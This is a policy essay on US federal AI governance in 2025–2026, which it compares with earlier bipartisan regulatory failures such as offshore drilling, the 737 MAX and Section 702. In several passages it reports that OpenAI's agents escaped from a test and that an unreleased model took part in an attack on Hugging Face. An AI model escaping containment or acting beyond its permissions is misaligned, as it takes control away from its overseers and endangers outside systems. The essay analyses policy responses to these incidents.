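The AI Safety Institute, directed by Elizabeth Kelly, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. The institute couldn't order a company to do anything. For access to models, it relied on voluntary agreements signed in 2024, in which OpenAI and Anthropic promised to share major new models before and after their release.

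In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The promise was odd because the institute's standards had always been voluntary.

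Under the new mandate, CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the testing, but was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It also took on work on rivals, such as looking for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and was to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That last duty is in tension with testing, because if CAISI finds that an American model is dangerous, it gives the European Commission an argument for the kind of regulation it is supposed to resist.

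Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie was right about the testing, which continued and later expanded. But Carvao had a point about priorities. Biden's order had listed evasion of human control among the dangers it covered, but the examples in CAISI's mandate left it out, a year before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test.

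The staff had already begun to address such problems. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) sketched how government and industry should respond when AI systems fail. By late November, NIST's list of publications included recommended practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The list also reflects the new interest in rivals, with entries on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai.

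The leadership was much less stable than the work. According to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, Collin Burns was asked to resign as director in spring 2026, after the White House realised he had once worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, replaced him in April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Fall was resigning after three months. The Commerce Department made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head as well. CyberScoop noted that the department gave no details of why Fall had left.

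The administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models is a more likely explanation for Burns's removal than concern about regulatory capture. The White House had let Sacks, a venture capitalist, lead its AI policy until March. Keeping people with industry ties out of a testing body could be a sensible precaution against capture, but if former employees of frontier developers can't run CAISI, it loses many of the people who best understand what it tests.

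There are no reliable figures for the centre's resources. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, doesn't list a budget, number of staff or director. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on a commercial site about grants, puts the centre's budget at $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. If that is right, its funding didn't grow while the number of companies it had agreements with more than doubled. Anthropic's contract with Accenture for outside evaluation is worth an average of $200 million a year, 20 times the centre's reported budget.

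The phrase "super intelligence" in the centre's third name comes from an executive order of September 2026, in which Trump adopted it as the government's term for AI. The mandate on the centre's page is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST's AI consortium also dropped "safety" from its name. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, it grew from about 200 members to about 280, but NIST has never published records of its meetings or achievements, so outsiders can't tell what was lost when the name changed.

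### The campaign against US state laws

The administration tried to stop US states from imposing their own AI requirements while it relaxed federal ones. After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI rules 99–1, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by linking American leadership in AI to national and economic security.

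The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that made models distort truthful answers or that burdened trade between states. Commerce would refer the laws it thought unconstitutional to a new AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, which could sue. The FTC was to issue a policy statement on AI and truthful outputs. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard, which the administration could use to argue that federal rules displaced state laws.

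The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026. But in May, two months after Commerce's deadline, National Law Review found that Commerce's list, the FTC's statement and the FCC's proceeding were all unfinished. The order may have discouraged some legislators, perhaps including some in New York, but it hadn't displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by the end of 2026.

The delay probably had a legal cause as well as an administrative one. An agency needs a federal statute to displace state law, and Congress had passed none for frontier models, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass one.

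FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework* lists six aims: protecting children, communities, intellectual property and free speech, enabling innovation, and overriding state AI laws. The White House didn't want a new AI regulator, and it opposed state laws that it saw as regulating how companies develop models. The framework would therefore have overridden laws like SB 53 without putting much in their place, which made it hard to persuade anyone worried about frontier models to support it. Republicans controlled both chambers but didn't pass it before the midterms.

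### Vetting models before release

The administration's attitude to testing changed in the spring. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding critical flaws in software that the company gave it only to a group of American businesses. On May 5, ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reported that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. The article described Mythos as a decisive reason for the change, but also noted that Sacks had left the White House in March. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had since taken over much of AI policy.

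National Law Review reported that the administration was also considering requiring government clearance before companies could release certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. This would have been much stricter than Biden's order, which required developers to submit their test results but let them release a model whatever the results were.

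The final plan was much weaker. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order does not require licensing or clearance. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Security agencies would use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models to cover. The Congressional Research Service warns that developers may decline to take part, that the definition of covered models may be too narrow and that 30 days may be too short. The order provided no new money.

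| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| What does the government get? | Reports, including the company's own test results | A chance to examine the model itself |
| When? | From the planning of a training run onwards | Up to 30 days before wider release |
| Which dangers? | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Mainly cyberattacks |
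| Can officials block a release under the order? | No | No |

Examining a model is better than reading its developer's report, but a review just before release comes too late for accidents inside a company. The 30-day review would have missed the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. Biden's order would probably have covered that model, and it required developers to report the results of tests for whether a model could copy or spread itself. A report wouldn't have prevented the escape by itself, but officials might have known that OpenAI was running such tests.

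The voluntary order also gives a misleading picture of how the administration behaved that summer, when it restricted Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer could refuse the 30-day review, but officials had other ways to stop it and had published no standard for when they would use them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, days after AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who led the SEC in Trump's first term. Hindustan Times reports that the force's members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are listed as outside participants.

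The force must report to Trump within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. The White House released few details, but according to press accounts, the force's charter covers standards for advanced models, civil liberties, the possible harm from too much regulation, and risks to services such as finance, energy and water. It also covers whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards.

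Clayton sounded sympathetic to such a duty. In an interview on October 17, reported by MeriTalk, he said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". He said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and he rejected the excuse that autonomous agents act independently of their makers. But he also wanted candid dialogue with developers that didn't hold them back, and expected governance to grow out of it. Some companies will admit more to officials who aren't about to punish them. However, the European Commission learned of some of the 2026 incidents from the press, which suggests that this approach has limits.

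A duty to report incidents would only partly restore what Trump abolished 21 months earlier, because Biden's order required reports before anything went wrong. The force can only make recommendations, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who works on AI policy, objected that its strategy would not last without authorisation from Congress. Biden's order also lacked that authorisation, so Trump could revoke it without Congress.

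Ferguson's role has received too little attention. He chairs the FTC and is helping to write the president's AI policy while his agency investigates OpenAI and Anthropic. Biden's order encouraged independent regulators such as the FTC to help but did not direct them to. Trump instructed the FTC directly in Executive Order 14365, and since the *Slaughter* decision he can dismiss its commissioners at will.

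The FTC's subpoenas should tell Ferguson more about the incidents than most officials know, which would help him design a reporting rule. But the White House is also negotiating with the companies he is investigating, and it could offer to drop a case in return for cooperation or threaten one against a company that criticises the president. Nothing public suggests that it has done either. A commissioner whom the president couldn't dismiss would have been freer to refuse to go along with this, and the public would have had less reason to wonder whether it was happening. However, the FTC hadn't always done as it was told. Five months after Trump asked for its policy statement, it still hadn't issued one.

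### The Democrats' new majorities

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. On December 1, Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer as majority leader over Chris Van Hollen, by 38 votes to 12. Scripps News' *Senate Democrats stick with Schumer despite leadership challenge* reports that six others abstained or voted for someone else. Van Hollen had campaigned for limits on AI and data centres, and for changing the Senate's rules, so his defeat slightly favours a cautious approach to regulation. But Schumer's office has promised comprehensive AI legislation.

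AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for independent testing of advanced models, clearer liability for developers and protection from rising electricity bills. Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent AI agency, though after *Slaughter* Congress probably could not protect the agency's head from dismissal.

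Democrats lack the votes to enact most of this on their own. The Korea Times' *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats* (2026) puts the new majority at 56 seats. Democrats would need 4 Republicans to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, the Senate minority's means of blocking a bill. To override a veto, they would need 11 in the Senate alone, if every senator voted. Schumer said Democrats would discuss whether to reform or abolish the filibuster. Abolishing it would make it easier to send Trump a bill, but not to override his veto.

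A bargain with the president looks more promising. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told reporters that Democrats could attach AI rules to routine bills that must pass every year, and that legislation is much more likely than people think. Trump could then stop a rule he disliked only by vetoing money or programmes he wanted. WPXI's *The Latest* quotes Trump as saying that he has the power of veto but that both sides "want to make deals". Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium on state AI laws, told the Associated Press that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV. Congress also already wants mandatory incident reports, which the Super Intelligence Force may recommend in February.

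Democrats can seek information from AI companies without Trump's signature. In October, while still in the minority, senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had acted in unintended ways. From January they can back such requests with committee subpoenas. The answers would provide something like the missing incident reports, but only while the committees stay interested.

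But they may struggle to agree among themselves. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a new select committee on AI, but Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders, who expect to chair existing committees, haven't endorsed it. Hickenlooper also acknowledged a perception that Congress had done nothing in the three years since Democrats formed an AI working group. In 2024, Schumer's group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. Democrats held the Senate and the White House at the time, but Republicans held the House, and Congress passed no law for frontier models.

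### Was it the change of party?

The change of party best explains the repeal of Biden's AI order in January 2025. Trump had promised lighter regulation, and he cancelled the order within a day of taking office, before his officials could have learned anything new about the risks. If Kamala Harris had won in 2024, developers would very probably still have been reporting to the government when Mythos appeared.

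The change of party explains the next two years much less well. The same president, with his party in control of Congress, dropped "safety" from the name of the testing body in 2025, then extended its testing to three more companies and considered licensing frontier models in 2026. This shift came after Anthropic built a model that could find critical flaws in the world's software, not after any rise in Republican support for Biden's policy.

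Sacks left shortly before the policy changed, which makes it harder to tell what caused the change. Mythos was probably the more important cause, because the June order deals almost entirely with cyberattacks, the danger that Mythos had made obvious. Advisers who simply liked regulation more than Sacks did would probably have gone further. Still, the White House might have reacted more slowly if Sacks had stayed. The July attack probably had a similar effect on the agenda, since Clayton's group took up incident reporting after a summer of incidents.

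Party did seem to limit how far the administration went in response to those events. After Mythos, it considered compulsory clearance but settled for a voluntary review, and it responded to the escaped agents with a voluntary accord and a task force. Leading Democrats wanted legal duties. The administration's use of export controls was an exception, as coercive as anything Democrats proposed. Trump's officials evidently had no objection in principle to stopping a company, but they objected to general rules, which would also have restricted their own discretion.

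Both parties were also divided internally. Republican senators helped defeat the moratorium on state laws, and a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047. Personnel changes did the most harm at CAISI, where three people held the top job within a few months in 2026. That turnover is hard to blame on the 2024 election, since all three served under Trump.

Public opinion has so far influenced candidates more than it has influenced the president. In a Reuters poll published in October, most voters wanted new regulations and thought both the administration and Congress were taking the risks of AI too lightly. Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force a month before the midterms, so he may have been responding to voters as well as to the incidents. But he had not accepted mandatory rules before his party's heavy defeat, and three days after it he offered to work with US states that "want to become RICH"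 from AI.

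## Why do both parties tolerate some abuses?

A new president can redirect an agency within months, and new administrations often correct abuses that the last one tolerated. But a party coming into office will correct an abuse only if it knows about it, objects to it, expects to gain by fixing it and has the power to do so. In several serious American regulatory failures since 2000, at least one of these conditions was missing whichever party governed.

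### Why might an opposition do nothing?

Both parties may tolerate some abuses because few voters are watching. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Few voters cared about the rules, and managers mostly got the ones they wanted, whichever party governed. Politicians had no votes to win by mastering the subject, so they deferred to the managers' expertise and let them help draft the rules. Culpepper calls this "quiet politics". Managers found it harder to get the rules they wanted on executive pay, which the public did follow.

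Companies can also give money to both parties. Research on Congress has mostly failed to show that donations change votes, but a legislator with many causes to choose from may well skip one that would annoy a donor.

Both parties sometimes tolerate an abuse because it is useful to whichever of them governs. A party can see a surveillance power as a threat while in opposition, then find it convenient once it takes office.

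Parties also have less reason to expose an abuse when voters would blame both of them. Suppose a party loses 4 percentage points of support when voters blame it alone for a scandal. If only the other party is guilty, exposing the scandal widens the accuser's lead by 4 points. If voters blame both parties equally, each loses 2 points and the lead stays the same, so the accuser has spent time and perhaps lost donors without gaining an advantage. A politician who had no part in the scandal could still gain recognition by exposing it, but party leaders have little reason to help.

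The last difficulty is in how legislators learn of problems. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish "police patrols", in which legislators examine a sample of an agency's work themselves, from "fire alarms", in which they give citizens and interest groups ways to complain and then wait for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz think legislators sensibly prefer alarms. Patrols waste time on agencies that are behaving well, whereas answering a complaint pleases the person who made it. But people who don't know that an agency has failed them can't complain, and a company can complain about a regulator that is doing its job.

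### Drilling in the Gulf of Mexico

Until 2010, the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and policed safety on the rigs. On April 20 of that year, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers.

The national commission that investigated the disaster reported in January 2011 that the pursuit of revenue had crowded out safety. In 1991, under the first President Bush, the agency had proposed requiring every operator to have a plan for managing safety risks. Companies preferred a voluntary scheme, which they got under Clinton. The agency still hadn't made the plans compulsory when the well blew out. In 2003, the second President Bush's White House opposed an attempt to collect better data on warning signs. In April 2009, under Obama,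 the agency approved BP's plan for the well without a detailed environmental review.

In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general found that about a third of the staff in one revenue programme had accepted gifts from oil companies. A year later Obama's interior secretary announced that he would close the programme, but he left safety inspection much as it was. A departmental review after the Deepwater Horizon explosion counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf.

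Both parties wanted the revenue and the oil from offshore drilling, and Americans hadn't seen a huge blowout in their own waters for about four decades. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Obama administration split up the agency and, in October 2010, finally made the safety plans compulsory, but Congress passed no comprehensive drilling-safety law. The parties then began to disagree openly. Obama's officials tightened the well-control rules in 2016, Trump's loosened them in 2019, and Biden's partly restored them in 2023.

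### Boeing's right to check itself

The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees certify much of an aircraft on its behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Delegation isn't an abuse in itself, but it becomes dangerous when the agency delegates more than it can check. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned about weak supervision of delegated work in 2011 and again in 2015, both times under Obama.

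In October 2018 Congress nevertheless told the FAA to delegate more fully. The House passed the bill 398 to 23 and the Senate 93 to 6, and Trump signed it on October 5. The long bill also renewed the FAA's funding, so delegation was probably not the main concern for most members who voted on it. Twenty-four days later a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

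In September 2020, the Democratic staff of a House committee published a long inquiry into the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. In both crashes, software called MCAS had pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing had known since a simulator test in 2012 that a pilot might take more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken activation, with catastrophic results. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of the test and didn't tell the agency. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

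Both parties tolerated the weak supervision, which the inspector general had reported publicly. Legislators had never heard of the faulty software, so they couldn't have tolerated it. Certification drew as little public attention as takeover law, and Boeing was a leading exporter with suppliers all over the country. Passengers couldn't have raised the alarm, because Boeing had left MCAS out of even the pilots' manuals. In December 2020, Congress passed a bipartisan law that gave the FAA more control over manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose critical systems.

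### A drug law that nobody voted against

In 2015 opioids killed more than 33,000 Americans. The following spring, Congress made it harder for the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to stop suspicious shipments of painkillers. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in March 2016, the House passed it without a recorded vote in April, and Obama signed it on April 19.

Before the new law, the DEA could freeze a distributor's shipments at once if they posed an "imminent danger" to the public. The new law required a substantial likelihood of an *immediate* threat of death, serious harm or drug abuse. A distributor's pills pass through a pharmacy, and perhaps a dealer, before they hurt anyone, so officials would struggle to prove that a shipment posed an immediate threat. The DEA's chief administrative judge, John Mulrooney, wrote in 2017 that the law made such freezes all but impossible.

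Sponsors from both parties said that unclear rules were keeping medicine from patients in pain. Distributors had been telling Congress much the same. Fire-alarm oversight worked in the sense that legislators acted on a complaint, but the complaint came from the regulated companies. Joseph Rannazzisi, who ran the DEA office that policed legal drugs, warned congressional staff in 2014 that the bill would protect criminals. He lost that job the next year, and the DEA didn't fight the final text.

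The Washington Post and 60 Minutes exposed this history in October 2017. They reported that the industry had spent $102 million over three years lobbying on this bill and others, and that its political committees had given at least $1.5 million to 23 of the lawmakers who sponsored versions of it. But in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the DEA had rarely frozen shipments since 2013, three years before the law, and that it had let oxycodone production rise by about 400% between 2002 and 2013. The law therefore formalised a decline in enforcement that had begun under the same administration.

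Tom Marino, the bill's House sponsor, lost his nomination as Trump's drug policy chief because of the publicity. But Congress didn't repeal the provision when it passed a large opioid law in 2018. US states and local governments achieved more in court, where the three largest distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion without admitting wrongdoing.

### Searching Americans' messages

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a court order for each target. The agencies also receive messages that Americans exchange with those targets. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search the collected messages for a particular American without a warrant.

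Congress passed the law in 2008, after journalists exposed a secret programme run by President George W. Bush. Presidents of both parties have since signed renewals. *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026) describes what may be the clearest abuse. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading Americans' messages in a small group of criminal investigations. The FBI never complied during the six years the rule lasted, about half of them under Trump and half under Biden. Goitein campaigns for reform, but Congress's response supports her complaint. In 2024 it replaced the rule with a ban on searches meant solely to find evidence of crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

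The FBI also broke its other search rules on a large scale. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* cites a surveillance court opinion of April 2022 that counted more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The Brennan Center for Justice quotes a federal privacy board's finding that improper searches related to civil unrest "numbered in the tens of thousands" in little more than a year. The Associated Press' *A key U.S. government surveillance tool should face new limits* (2023) reported that the board's Democratic majority recommended requiring court approval to read Americans' messages, and that Biden's officials opposed this.

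In April 2024, a House amendment to require a warrant failed on a 212–212 tie. The amendment made exceptions for emergencies, consent and certain cyberattacks, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *Vote Series II* (2024). Roll Call's *House approves surveillance authority reauthorization bill* (2024) reports that 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats voted for it, and 86 Republicans and 126 Democrats against. The House then renewed Section 702 for two years by 273 votes to 147.

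Politicians' positions have depended heavily on whether they were in power. As a senator, Biden voted against the 2008 law. In 2024 his administration lobbied hard against the warrant requirement while Trump, then out of office, urged legislators to "kill FISA", as CyberScoop's *House passes extension of expiring surveillance authorities* reported. By April 2026 Trump was president again and wanted an 18-month renewal with no changes. Kim (2026), in *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*, reports that 20 Republicans helped block it.

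Later that month the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). The Senate rejected the bill's unrelated ban on a government digital currency, and the two chambers agreed on a 45-day extension instead. On June 5 the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the House bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Six days later a shorter extension failed in the House, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 expired on June 12.

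Democrats opposed extending Section 702 after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Abuse of the programme wasn't the main reason it expired. The expiry has changed little so far. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection can continue until existing court authorisations run out, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives that date as March 17, 2027. According to Banner and Backbone, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that the number of messages collected hadn't fallen substantially.

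Some senior Democrats wanted to renew the warrantless surveillance power before their party took over Congress. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, urged Congress to act before January because the new majority would pass "a very different 702". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which would spare members a separate vote on warrants. As of early December, Congress had not restored the law.

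The FBI reports that its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but these figures may be incomplete. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes an unpublished 2026 ruling that reportedly criticised agencies for using filters to find Americans' messages without logging those searches.

### Tolerance or something more innocent?

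Each case has an innocent explanation, and each explanation covers only part of the record.

| Case | Likely mechanism | Innocent explanation | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore drilling | Shared interest in oil and revenue | Officials trusted a good recent safety record | A wait of 19 years for compulsory safety plans |
| 737 MAX | Quiet politics | Legislators didn't know about MCAS | More delegation after two public warnings |
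| Opioid law | Industry complaints and donors in both parties | Members thought they were helping patients | Leaving the provision in place after 2017 |
| Section 702 | Usefulness to whoever governs | Many members sincerely thought a warrant rule would be dangerous | The FBI's disregard of the 2018 rule |

Honest disagreement is a plausible explanation for the votes on surveillance. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government doesn't need a warrant to read information it already lawfully holds, and notes that the surveillance court has agreed four times. A federal district court has since ruled the other way. Intelligence officials also warn that agents often need to search early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence for a warrant. A member of Congress who accepts these arguments and votes against a warrant rule isn't tolerating an abuse. But the arguments don't excuse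 the FBI for ignoring a rule that Congress had already passed.

After the tied vote of 2024, majorities in both chambers chose to renew Section 702 without a warrant requirement. Deadlock usually keeps an existing law alive, but Section 702 would have expired that year if Congress had not agreed to renew it.

Ignorance is hardest to rule out as an explanation in the opioid case, because the bill passed without a recorded vote and most members may not have read it. But it stopped being a good excuse in October 2017, when one of the country's largest newspapers explained what the law did.

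Public attention seems to matter, as Culpepper would expect. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* suggests that Americans last discussed surveillance widely after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks. In June 2014 the House voted 293–123 to cut off money for warrantless searches of Americans' messages, but the measure didn't become law. The House rejected a similar proposal 198–222 in 2016, shortly after a terrorist attack in Orlando.

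### Two presidents, two sets of promises

In AI policy, Biden and Trump both asked developers for voluntary commitments. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted Biden's in July 2023. Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon accepted only Biden's commitments.

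| Subject | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test new models before release for biological, cyber and social risks, among others | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Unintended hacking | No specific promise | Make sure models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside experts help test models | An outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the company's controls work |
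| Responsibility inside the company | No specific structure | An internal team and an independent board committee |
| Sharing information | Share information on risks with other companies and governments | Companies meet to set standards |
| Theft of models | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | No specific promise |
| Public information | Publish models' abilities and limits, and help people identify AI-generated content | No specific promise |
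| Social harms | Research bias, discrimination and privacy | No specific promise |
| Penalty for breach | None | None |

The accord deals better than the 2023 commitments with the danger that had become obvious by 2026. It covers training as well as release, and it requires a board member to answer for problems. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or standard method of testing. The 2023 commitments covered more subjects and promised more information to the government and the public.

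Five of the six signatories had already promised outside testing in 2023, including Nvidia, which joined the earlier commitments that September. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched those promises. The companies averaged a little over half the available points overall, but only 17% for protecting model weights. The 17% may understate their security, because companies have good reason to keep such measures secret, but the public had no way to check.

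Both texts anticipated legislation. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulation covered much the same ground, and the accord concedes that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But Biden followed the promises with compulsory reporting three months later, whereas Trump presented his accord as "self-policing", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Biden was hardly tolerating abuses by relying on promises for three months while an order was drafted. The charge is stronger against Congress, which did not follow either set of promises with legislation.

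### Nine closed meetings

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that technology executives got extraordinary access while the press and public couldn't attend. The Senate has released no full record of the discussions. The forums led to a report that emphasised new funding for AI and offered little on safeguards. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data then failed despite support from both parties.

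Hickok and Rotenberg asked Schumer in 2023 to open the meetings, so they are defending their own advice. They think public sessions would have helped people understand the proposals and press for them. That is plausible, but the Senate's open hearings on AI that year, including the one at which Altman proposed licensing, didn't produce a law either. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations.

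Deadlock explains the Democrats' failure better than tolerance does. They lost the House in January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and never again controlled both chambers under Biden. Republicans controlled both from 2025, though they still needed Democratic votes to pass most bills in the Senate. According to WFTV, they focused on innovation and made no major push for safeguards. Most of them shared Trump's view that AI needed little regulation, so this was largely an honest disagreement with the Democrats.

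Congress could still pass large bipartisan bills when enough members wanted them. On December 1, 2026, the House gave final approval to faster permits for power plants, pipelines and data centres, among other projects, by 249 votes to 176. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that 46 House Democrats and 15 Senate Democrats voted for it. The law benefits the industry but also makes large technology users help pay for electricity grid upgrades. Congress agreed to speed up construction of AI infrastructure before it agreed on any safety duty for frontier developers.

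### Buying what a warrant would protect

The government's purchase of personal data is the closest example of an AI-related abuse that both parties have tolerated. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location records from a phone company. Agencies can avoid that requirement by buying similar data from brokers, who get much of it from phone apps. In September 2023 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported that three of the department's agencies had used purchased location data in 2019 and 2020, under Trump, without following privacy rules.

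House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 4639* (2024) records that the House voted 219–199 for a bill to ban such purchases without a court order. Biden's White House opposed the bill, and the Democratic-controlled Senate never voted on it. Congress didn't pass a ban in the next two years under Republican control either. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) shows that campaigners were still asking for one in November.

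AI makes the practice more dangerous because it can combine millions of records, more than any team of analysts could read. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* quotes a coalition letter warning that AI is making it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse Americans' data. The public doesn't know how much agencies already do this, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over domestic surveillance suggests that it is a practical concern.

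Defenders of the purchases point out that advertisers and foreign governments can buy the same data, so a ban would restrict only American agencies. This is a reasonable argument, but unlike an advertiser, the government can arrest people. Leaders of both parties have had several years to act, warnings about surveillance and data in two inspector general reports, and a bill that had already passed one chamber. They seem to have tolerated the purchases, most likely because the purchases benefit whoever runs the agencies.

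Another possible case is the exemption of national security systems from the White House's rules on how agencies use AI. Biden's budget office included the exemption in 2024, and Trump's kept it in 2025. But Biden issued separate rules for those systems, and no public audit has shown that the exemption hides abuses, so the evidence doesn't yet show that both parties are tolerating any.

### Evidence that AI is different

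AI policy as a whole doesn't fit the pattern well. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, the House by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May. Fire-alarm oversight works best when victims know they have been harmed and can describe the harm to legislators, as these victims could. That September, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced models, though Congress hasn't passed their bill.

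Politicians from both parties have also defended US states' right to regulate AI. Before the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium, and so did 17 Republican governors. State officials had a strong interest in protecting their own powers, whatever they thought of AI.

Voters now pay attention to AI too. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also supported restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. According to Culpepper's theory, this attention should make it harder for companies to get their way.

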